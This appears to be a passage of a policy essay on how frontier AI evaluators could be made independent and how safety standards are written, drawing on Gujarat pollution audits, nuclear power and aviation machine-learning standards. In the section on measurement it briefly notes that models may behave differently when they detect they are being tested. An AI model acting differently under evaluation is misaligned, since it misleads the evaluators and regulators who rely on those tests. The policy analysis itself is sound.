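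Several features of the Gujarat system would be hard to reproduce for AI. A second laboratory can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment. Rerunning an AI test would also expose invented or careless results, but both evaluators might be using a test that misses the danger. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of interchangeable audit firms. There are only a few leading AI developers, and perhaps two or three groups with the skills to test for a particular risk, so assigning evaluators by lot would change much less. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need a lot of time to understand a client.

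The misconduct in Gujarat was also cruder. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators make up their results. The worry is that they may soften a conclusion or leave out an awkward question, which is harder to detect with a backcheck.

### How independent are AI evaluators?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Conrad Stosz chairs, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for "embedding" outside evaluators inside developers. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a longer set of recommendations published that January, describes how professional auditors could examine a whole company as well as its models.

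| Question | AI Evaluator Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The company, which should take in several organisations | Letting companies choose has caused recurring problems elsewhere, and standard contract terms could limit shopping around |
| Who pays? | Anyone, if pay does not depend on the findings and funding survives unwelcome ones | Auditors should not depend heavily on one client, and alternatives to company payment need urgent research |
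| What may they see? | Whatever the company's own senior risk staff can see | More at higher levels of assurance, including model weights, internal records and staff interviews |
| Who publishes? | The evaluator, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details | Auditors and companies can publish a shortened version, while boards and sometimes regulators get the full report |
| What follows a bad finding? | The company may not retaliate, and the evaluator can go straight to its board | Investors, insurers and customers can take the result into account |

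The letter is strongest on access and publication. It lets the company choose the evaluator and doesn't require the company to act on a dangerous result. Its signatories acknowledge that the list is incomplete and want such conditions to become enforceable.

Current practice falls well short of the standards in both documents. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators with employee-like access. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. The letter, which came out within days of the announcement, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

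An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer in other ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets early access to models and free computing power. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Evaluators also told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

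Other evaluators have been short of time, as SecureBio was. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Most evaluators also had no more access than an ordinary user as of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI in general. It recommends the second for the leading developers in the near future. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible, so even an auditor with neutral funding and a cooperative client would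 still have to take some of the company's statements on trust.

Personal ties can also complicate independence. METR investigated a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

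Such ties are common because the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on both nuclear power and AI, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably met one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring experts who own shares in a developer from leading an audit of that company, but letting them work on a narrow technical part of it if they disclose the shares.

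Legislators have begun to set rules for evaluators. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for IVOs and another that creates a registry of evaluators. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. His warning is reasonable, but under a voluntary system a company can refuse to be assessed at all.

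### Will developer-paid verifiers be lenient?

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks such verifiers would tend to go easy on their clients. The argument in Weil (2026), *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, runs roughly as follows:

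1. Developers choose and pay the IVOs that judge them.
2. IVOs compete with one another and depend on repeat business.
3. A developer that can choose will look for an IVO that grades gently.
4. Lenient IVOs will therefore gain clients and strict ones will lose them.
5. Other pressures, such as reputation and the threat of losing a licence, are too weak to prevent this.

The first premise describes the bill accurately. The second is especially plausible for AI because there would be so few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An IVO whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. The bill's top tier may not include that many companies, although an IVO could also earn money from other work.

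The third premise is less certain. A developer might want a strict verifier because a respected certificate would reassure its customers. Weil accepts that this happens with Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products. But people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might injure, so they care whether the tests are good. An AI model that carries out a cyberattack may harm people who never bought or used it, and they have no influence over which IVO the developer hires. A law can also make certification more valuable, as California's failed bill SB 813 would have done by giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

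In Gujarat, plants that could choose their auditors got cheap and often false reports. This is some evidence for the third and fourth premises, but it does not show that a specialist independent verification organization (IVO) with a public reputation would behave as badly as those auditors did.

### Can the threat of losing a licence keep verifiers honest?

Supporters of IVOs reply that the government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that graded too leniently. Weil answers that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had both, he argues, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

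A government that checks the work of IVOs would need staff as skilled as theirs, but it could have far fewer of them, because it would only have to repeat a sample of the evaluations. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings. If a full evaluation took ten specialists a month, and IVOs carried out 20 a year, repeating four of them would take 40 specialist-months, compared with 200 for all 20.

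The Gujarat case also shows that the power to revoke a licence achieves little if nobody checks the reports. Auditors there could already lose their certification for false reports, yet they filed many. Their behaviour changed when they also faced backchecks and a different system of pay.

Revocation would also be awkward in a small market. If only three IVOs could assess the risk of a biological attack, a regulator might hesitate to close one, and the IVOs would know that. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be a competitive market or a single IVO. A single IVO would stop developers from shopping around, but would remove the competition that is supposed to improve IVOs' methods. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, so a developer could not escape a strict IVO by going without one.

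### Mandatory insurance

Weil would rather give the job to someone who loses money when the assessment is wrong. Under his plan, AI developers would have to carry liability insurance, so an insurer would pay for harm they caused. The insurer would hire its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and could require safety measures as a condition of cover. It would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge how safe a model is.

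An insurer that was too lenient would charge too little and eventually lose money on claims. This gives it a reason to be accurate that a developer-paid IVO lacks. Insurers have long had a role in engineering safety. In 1894, fire insurers backed the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories, and many of the inspectors who sign off reactor vessels work for insurers. But an insurer's employee is not automatically impartial, as T. R. Hardin's part in the Hydrolevel affair showed.

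The plan is weakest on the largest disasters, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model causes $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $20 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A premium based on that loss would account for only 2% of the expected damage. Weil therefore wants public oversight of extreme risks as well, and suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. US nuclear plant owners already have a similar arrangement. He also argues that many precautions against smaller losses, such as better security against theft, would make a catastrophe less likely.

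Insurance depends on the courts too. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer never has to pay for a certain kind of harm, its insurer has no reason to prevent that harm.

Insurers may not want the job. AIG and two other large insurers have asked US regulators for permission to explore excluding claims arising from businesses' use of AI, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that cyber insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security.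 These problems mostly concern businesses that use AI, and a legal requirement could give an insurer more leverage over a developer. But the insurer would still need a trustworthy evaluator with enough access, and evaluators are still asking for that access.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much experience of losses, and that they can charge more when a risk is hard to assess. Charging more for such risks would reward developers for being open. It could also make insurance very expensive at first, although Weil thinks AI companies can afford premiums in proportion to the risks they create.

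### A common fund

A simpler change would leave evaluators in place but stop each developer from choosing and paying its own. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund, financed mainly by the leading AI companies, that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the proposal's spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors so that none grew too close to one company.

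Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, has endorsed the approach. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to direct payment, including industry levies, pools run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

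A common fund comes closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat, and it would weaken the first premise of Weil's argument. An assessor who upset one developer could still get work from the fund. However, the developers might all prefer lenient assessments, and they could jointly press the fund's managers for them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the industry a good deal of influence over how the fund is set up. A compulsory levy controlled by a regulator would be safer, but it would require a law.

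The fund would also need its own backchecks. It could pay a second team to repeat a random share of the assessments and give more work to the assessors whose results the repeats confirmed. For $10 million, it could buy ten assessments at an illustrative $1 million each, or eight assessments and two repeats. Repeats would take up evaluators when the field already has too few, but without them the fund would have little idea which assessors were doing careful work.

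Koivula and Tlaie also call for sufficient access, a protected way to report interference, and sanctions against companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund would struggle to enforce any of these because developers could leave it.

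## Does the case for industry drafting carry over from nuclear power and aviation to AI?

Well-paid and independent evaluators would still need a good standard to apply. In nuclear power and aviation, industry committees write many of the standards, and anyone who wants the same for AI can point to decades of mostly safe reactors and flights. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers know more about their products than anyone else.
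2. Reviewers can recognise a weak draft.
3. The property that the standard tests is stable and measurable.
4. Reviewers can see the evidence they need and have the power to reject the draft.
5. Companies have an interest in one another's safety.
6. Failures lead to corrections in the standard.
7. Drafting keeps pace with the technology.
8. Therefore, industry can write the first draft without putting the public at much greater risk.

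Developers' knowledge is the reason to let them draft standards, and the other premises explain why those standards should be good enough to rely on. If one of these other premises fails, something else has to make up for it. For AI, the premise about knowledge mostly holds. The premises about reviewers, shared interest and learning from failures hold only if governments or companies set up the right arrangements. The premises about measurement and pace are the weakest.

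*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern the atomic bomb, military strategy or international treaties, but a newer and fairly optimistic group looks at domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, that it changes quickly and that private companies dominate it. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can still be useful by supplying concepts, making ambitious proposals easier to discuss and showing what won't work.

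The review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether their advice is sound. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably removed some authors who saw little to learn from the analogy. Still, looking for where a nuclear arrangement would fail in AI is a sensible way to test the argument above.

### What developers know

AI developers have the training data, the unreleased models and the results of experiments that nobody else has run, such as the perplexity figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published.

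However, a developer understands its model less well than Doosan understands a reactor vessel. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about a draft aviation standard for machine learning, explains why. People design ordinary software for people to read, and can trace each piece of code to a requirement. In machine learning, the training process sets the numbers inside the model, and people can't directly understand the resulting design. The developer's advantage is therefore mostly in data and experience.

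Developers also don't know everything about how people will use a model. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI had not anticipated this in its evaluations of GPT-3.5. Specialists in biology or computer security may also know more than the developer about a particular harm. Developers' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to include them in drafting, but a weaker reason to let them draft alone.

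### Reviewers who can spot a weak draft

The FAA gave a good example of competent review in November 2026, when it accepted ASTM's latest specification for small aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. But it declined to accept some provisions on preventing loss of control for all aircraft, and it limited the use of a simplified method for calculating structural loads. Its staff could draw on the agency's decades of experience certifying small aircraft.

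Aviation regulators had no such experience with machine learning and had to acquire it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set up an internal AI task force in October 2018, eight months before the industry's drafting committee began work. EASA published its first usable guidance on machine learning in December 2021, according to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025). In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says it also ran a research project on practical ways to test models and their training data. By the time the committee had a mature draft, EASA had its own account of what evidence a manufacturer should provide and could compare the two.

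Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA, for its part, was concerned that the draft concentrated on how developers build a model and paid too little attention to the finished product. The FAA wanted measurements such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

So regulators can learn to review a new technology, but it helps if they start learning before the industry's draft arrives. The premise that regulators can review the technology could hold for frontier AI in any country that pays for enough reviewers. It currently holds better in Britain, whose testing institute is much better funded, than in the United States.

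### Is there anything stable to measure?

An inspector who measures a crack in a weld today should get about the same answer tomorrow. This is true of much of what the ASME Code covers, though the tests with sump debris showed that nuclear engineers couldn't always count on it.

Machine learning makes measurement harder, even in aviation. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. The committee first had to work out why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* puts it. One reason involves DO-178C, which sets how thoroughly tests must exercise a program. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input to a neural network activates all the artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test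 can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

The committee's draft is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In outline, a manufacturer would:

1. Specify what the machine-learning part of the system has to do.
2. Collect suitable data and divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the model.
4. Check the data and the trained model against the requirements.
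5. Check that the model still performs as well on the aircraft's own computer, which may be much less powerful than the one used for training.
6. Apply the ordinary standards for software, hardware and system safety to the rest.

The committee made this manageable by narrowing the scope. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, but only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The model must stop learning before it enters service. It can't perform any function above Level C, so its failure could have major effects but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

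A project at Collins Aerospace, where one of Bezzecchi's co-authors works, shows how much it helps for an AI system to have a narrow function. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is classified at Level D, meaning a failure would have only minor effects. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed on how Collins could show compliance with the existing rules.

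Tests alone can't justify much more ambitious uses, because they would take too many hours. If failures happen independently at a constant rate, an engineer needs about 3/*p* hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* per hour. That is about 300,000 hours for a major failure, which is limited to once in 100,000 hours, and about three billion for a catastrophic failure, which is limited to once in a billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would reach 300,000 hours in about five weeks, but would need 1,000 years to reach three billion. Aviation standards therefore also call for evidence of how carefully people built the system. For machine learning, the committee has not agreed what evidence would be enough at Levels A and B, and EASA doesn't yet accept its use at those levels.

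The committee's restrictions would exclude the general-purpose models that frontier developers sell. These models do far more than recommend an altitude, and many of their tasks have no agreed right answer. Developers also train them partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later issue. The models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

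Rare failures are a problem in AI evaluation too. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in a million conversations. An evaluator who runs 10,000 random tests has about a 1% chance of seeing this. If people have a billion conversations with the model, it will happen about 1,000 times. Evaluators can improve their chances by searching for the conditions that cause the failure, but then the result depends on how well they search.

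One response is to ask for evidence about a model's development as well as its behaviour. Safety cases are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry began using them formally in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on whether a finished model seems safe to release. They argue that aerospace systems are safe to use because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

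The FAA made nearly the opposite complaint about the draft aviation standard, but the two complaints are compatible. A careful process makes faults less likely, and tests of the finished system give some evidence of whether the process worked. For AI, it is hard to know which processes make a model safe, whereas aviation committees had decades of experience with ordinary software before they wrote DO-178C.

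Some properties of AI models are easier to measure, such as how many simulated networks a model breaks into or how often a safeguard blocks a fixed set of requests. An industry committee could reasonably start with these. The case for industry drafting is much weaker for claims that a model will behave safely in general.

### Access and authority

Reviewers' access and authority depend mainly on the law. An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a new airliner without a type certificate, so it has a strong reason to answer the FAA's questions. EASA can already set special conditions for individual machine-learning projects. It has also proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and hopes to build a framework it can later extend to other parts of aviation.

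The European Commission can enforce frontier model developers' duties under the same Act. In the United States, outside evaluators mostly depend on developers' permission, and no agency is responsible for accepting or rejecting an industry evaluation standard. The premise is therefore false there today, but Congress could change that more easily than anyone could make a general-purpose model simple to measure.

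Legal power isn't enough. The FAA had the authority to examine MCAS closely but delegated the work to Boeing. A reviewer of AI standards would need access to the tests, the failed runs and the most capable version of the model, and would need to use that access.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best evidence that competitors can care about one another's safety comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident turned many people against nuclear power, which hurt utilities that had nothing to do with the plant. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

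INPO relies mainly on peer inspection. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes INPO staff and experienced people from other companies. The team watches operators at work, interviews employees and compares the plant with INPO's performance objectives. INPO then rates the plant and reports to the company's chief executive. It keeps the ratings from the public but has shared them with other chief executives at private meetings, which can be very uncomfortable for the head of a badly run plant.

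Plant owners also face financial pressure. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost if damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened.

The political scientist Joseph Rees described this arrangement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the belief that an accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry. Rees thought INPO had greatly improved safety, but his account shows that INPO needed the NRC. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and top executives left.

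INPO is also better evidence about checking plants than about drafting standards. It writes its own objectives for running a plant well, but these don't replace the NRC's regulations or the ASME Code.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that voluntary initiatives could also help make frontier AI safer by drawing on companies' expertise and resources. They take four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. They studied industries in which voluntary initiatives had been key to improving safety, so their cases can show how such initiatives succeed but not how often. The oil industry also set up a safety body after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but put it inside its lobbying organisation.

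### Are AI rivals hostages of each other?

Leading AI developers differ from the utilities that founded INPO in several ways:

| Question | US nuclear operators in 1979 | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do they compete for customers? | Mostly not, because utilities served separate areas | Yes, directly |
| Would one company's accident hurt the others? | Yes, through public opposition and new NRC requirements | Probably, if it were a disaster, but a smaller failure might send customers to a rival |
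| Do they share the cost of an accident? | Yes, by law | No |
| Can they safely inspect one another? | Usually, since running a plant involves few trade secrets | Only with strict limits, since a visitor could learn valuable methods |

Competition is probably the most important difference. An AI developer that delays a model by a month may well lose customers to a competitor, whereas a utility that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose its customers to a neighboring utility. RAND, which studied security rules in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care, notes that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether AI companies can regulate themselves.

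But competitors can still cooperate. INPO survived after many American reactors began selling power in competitive markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are fierce rivals, yet they are planning a joint standards body. They also share an interest in preventing an AI catastrophe, which would almost certainly bring strict new laws for all of them.

The shared interest seems strongest for very large disasters, which a company under pressure may also find easiest to dismiss as unlikely. Governments could strengthen that interest by making developers share the cost of a catastrophe, as Weil suggests, or by requiring insurance that costs more for careless companies. Without such measures, a committee of AI developers would have less reason than nuclear operators to be strict with one another.

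### Learning from failures

Standards in nuclear power and aviation improved after failures. The hole at Davis-Besse led to better inspections of reactor vessel heads, and RTCA replaced its battery standard a few years after the fire on the 787. These failures were hard to miss, and investigators had physical evidence to examine.

Failures are in some ways easier to study and correct in AI than in nuclear power or aviation. An engineer can often save the exact input that caused a failure and run it again hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a plane crash. The developer can then correct the model for every customer at once, except those using copies they have already downloaded. Because so many people use the models, developers also see far more minor failures than reactor designers do.

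Many AI failures may go unnoticed or unreported. A criminal who gets useful advice from a model won't report it, and a developer may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing incident. Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will have to report. That would make it harder to explain away a near miss, especially if an outside body kept the list. EASA similarly suggests that regulators ask how a company will detect declining performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service.

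Even good reporting can't provide experience of disasters that haven't happened. The Japanese tsunami method relied on a few centuries of records and did not account for an earthquake larger than any in them. Frontier AI has a much shorter record, and its products keep changing. Feedback could work well for frequent and visible failures if reporting is compulsory, but it offers much less protection against a first catastrophe.

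### Seven years on one aviation standard

Consensus can also be slow, as the joint committee on machine learning in aviation has shown. It began in June 2019 and planned to publish its first report, on gaps in existing standards, within six months, but the report came out in April 2021. The committee finished a list of definitions in December 2024, and a first SAE ballot on the main draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from non-members too.

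The committee has repeatedly postponed publication. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. The joint presentation to the FAA in August 2025 gave a target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved it to the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. If the committee meets that date, the work will have taken seven and a half years, and the standard will exclude reinforcement learning and the most safety-critical functions.

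EASA has covered more topics in less time. In June, EASA (2026) opened its latest proposed guidance for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a human may not be present. However, this is guidance for discussion, and EASA didn't need companies and regulators on two continents to agree on it.

EASA is moving more slowly on its binding rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, refers to the committee's unfinished draft. The proposal leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had not yet published its responses or a planned second proposal, Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

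In the United States, even the research is slow to appear. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the Transportation Department's online library, is dated June 2026, though the work it covers ended in September 2024.

Slow drafting does less harm in aviation because regulators can keep a new system out of service until they have a way to assess it. They can also approve individual projects in the meantime, as the FAA did with Collins. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, release models whether or not a standard is ready. METR's estimates suggest that a large improvement in prediction now takes about five months, roughly enough time for an ASME committee to hold one ballot, collect public comments and vote again if nothing goes wrong.

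AI companies could write a standard faster than the aviation committee has, as the Nuclear Energy Institute did after Fukushima. But the institute didn't need a balanced committee's agreement, and the NRC reviewed what it wrote. Much of the time in a consensus process goes into hearing and answering objections, so a faster process usually leaves more of the criticism to the reviewer.

### A standing board instead of fixed standards

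Manheim and colleagues argue that writing fixed standards for AI is "actively harmful", because inconsistent standards multiply, get ignored and quickly become outdated. A test can become obsolete when a developer changes the model, when a larger model gains an unexpected ability, when someone connects the model to new tools, or when another technology makes the model's knowledge more dangerous. For example, a model that poses little biological risk today might pose more once better protein-design software is available.

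"The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards" proposes a permanent board that would write auditing methods and keep them up to date. Auditors would examine a company's models, how it develops and monitors them, and its safety culture, including whether its managers take warnings seriously. People whom AI might harm would have a say in what auditors examine. ASME's usual interest categories don't guarantee such people a say.

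A permanent board would avoid the delay of setting up a new committee for each problem, and it could withdraw a bad test without waiting for a full new edition. But ASME's committees are already permanent and revise the Code every two years, and the aviation committee has existed since 2019. A board would be faster than these committees only if it had full-time staff, firm deadlines and a simpler way to make decisions.

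Frequent updates also create a risk, because a board that could revise an AI test at any time could also weaken it, perhaps just before an important release. The NRC guards against a similar risk by approving dated editions of the ASME Code, so that a committee can't change the law by itself. The SEC can suspend some of FINRA's minor rule changes after they take effect. An AI regulator could adopt a similar compromise, letting the board tighten a test at once but requiring advance approval to loosen one.

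The board could also update different parts of a standard at different speeds. Rules on how to report failed runs, how to calculate uncertainty and how much access an evaluator needs should stay useful for years, so they could go through a slow consensus process. The test tasks and thresholds might need changing every few months. Different people would have to write and check the new tasks, and there are still very few who can do either.
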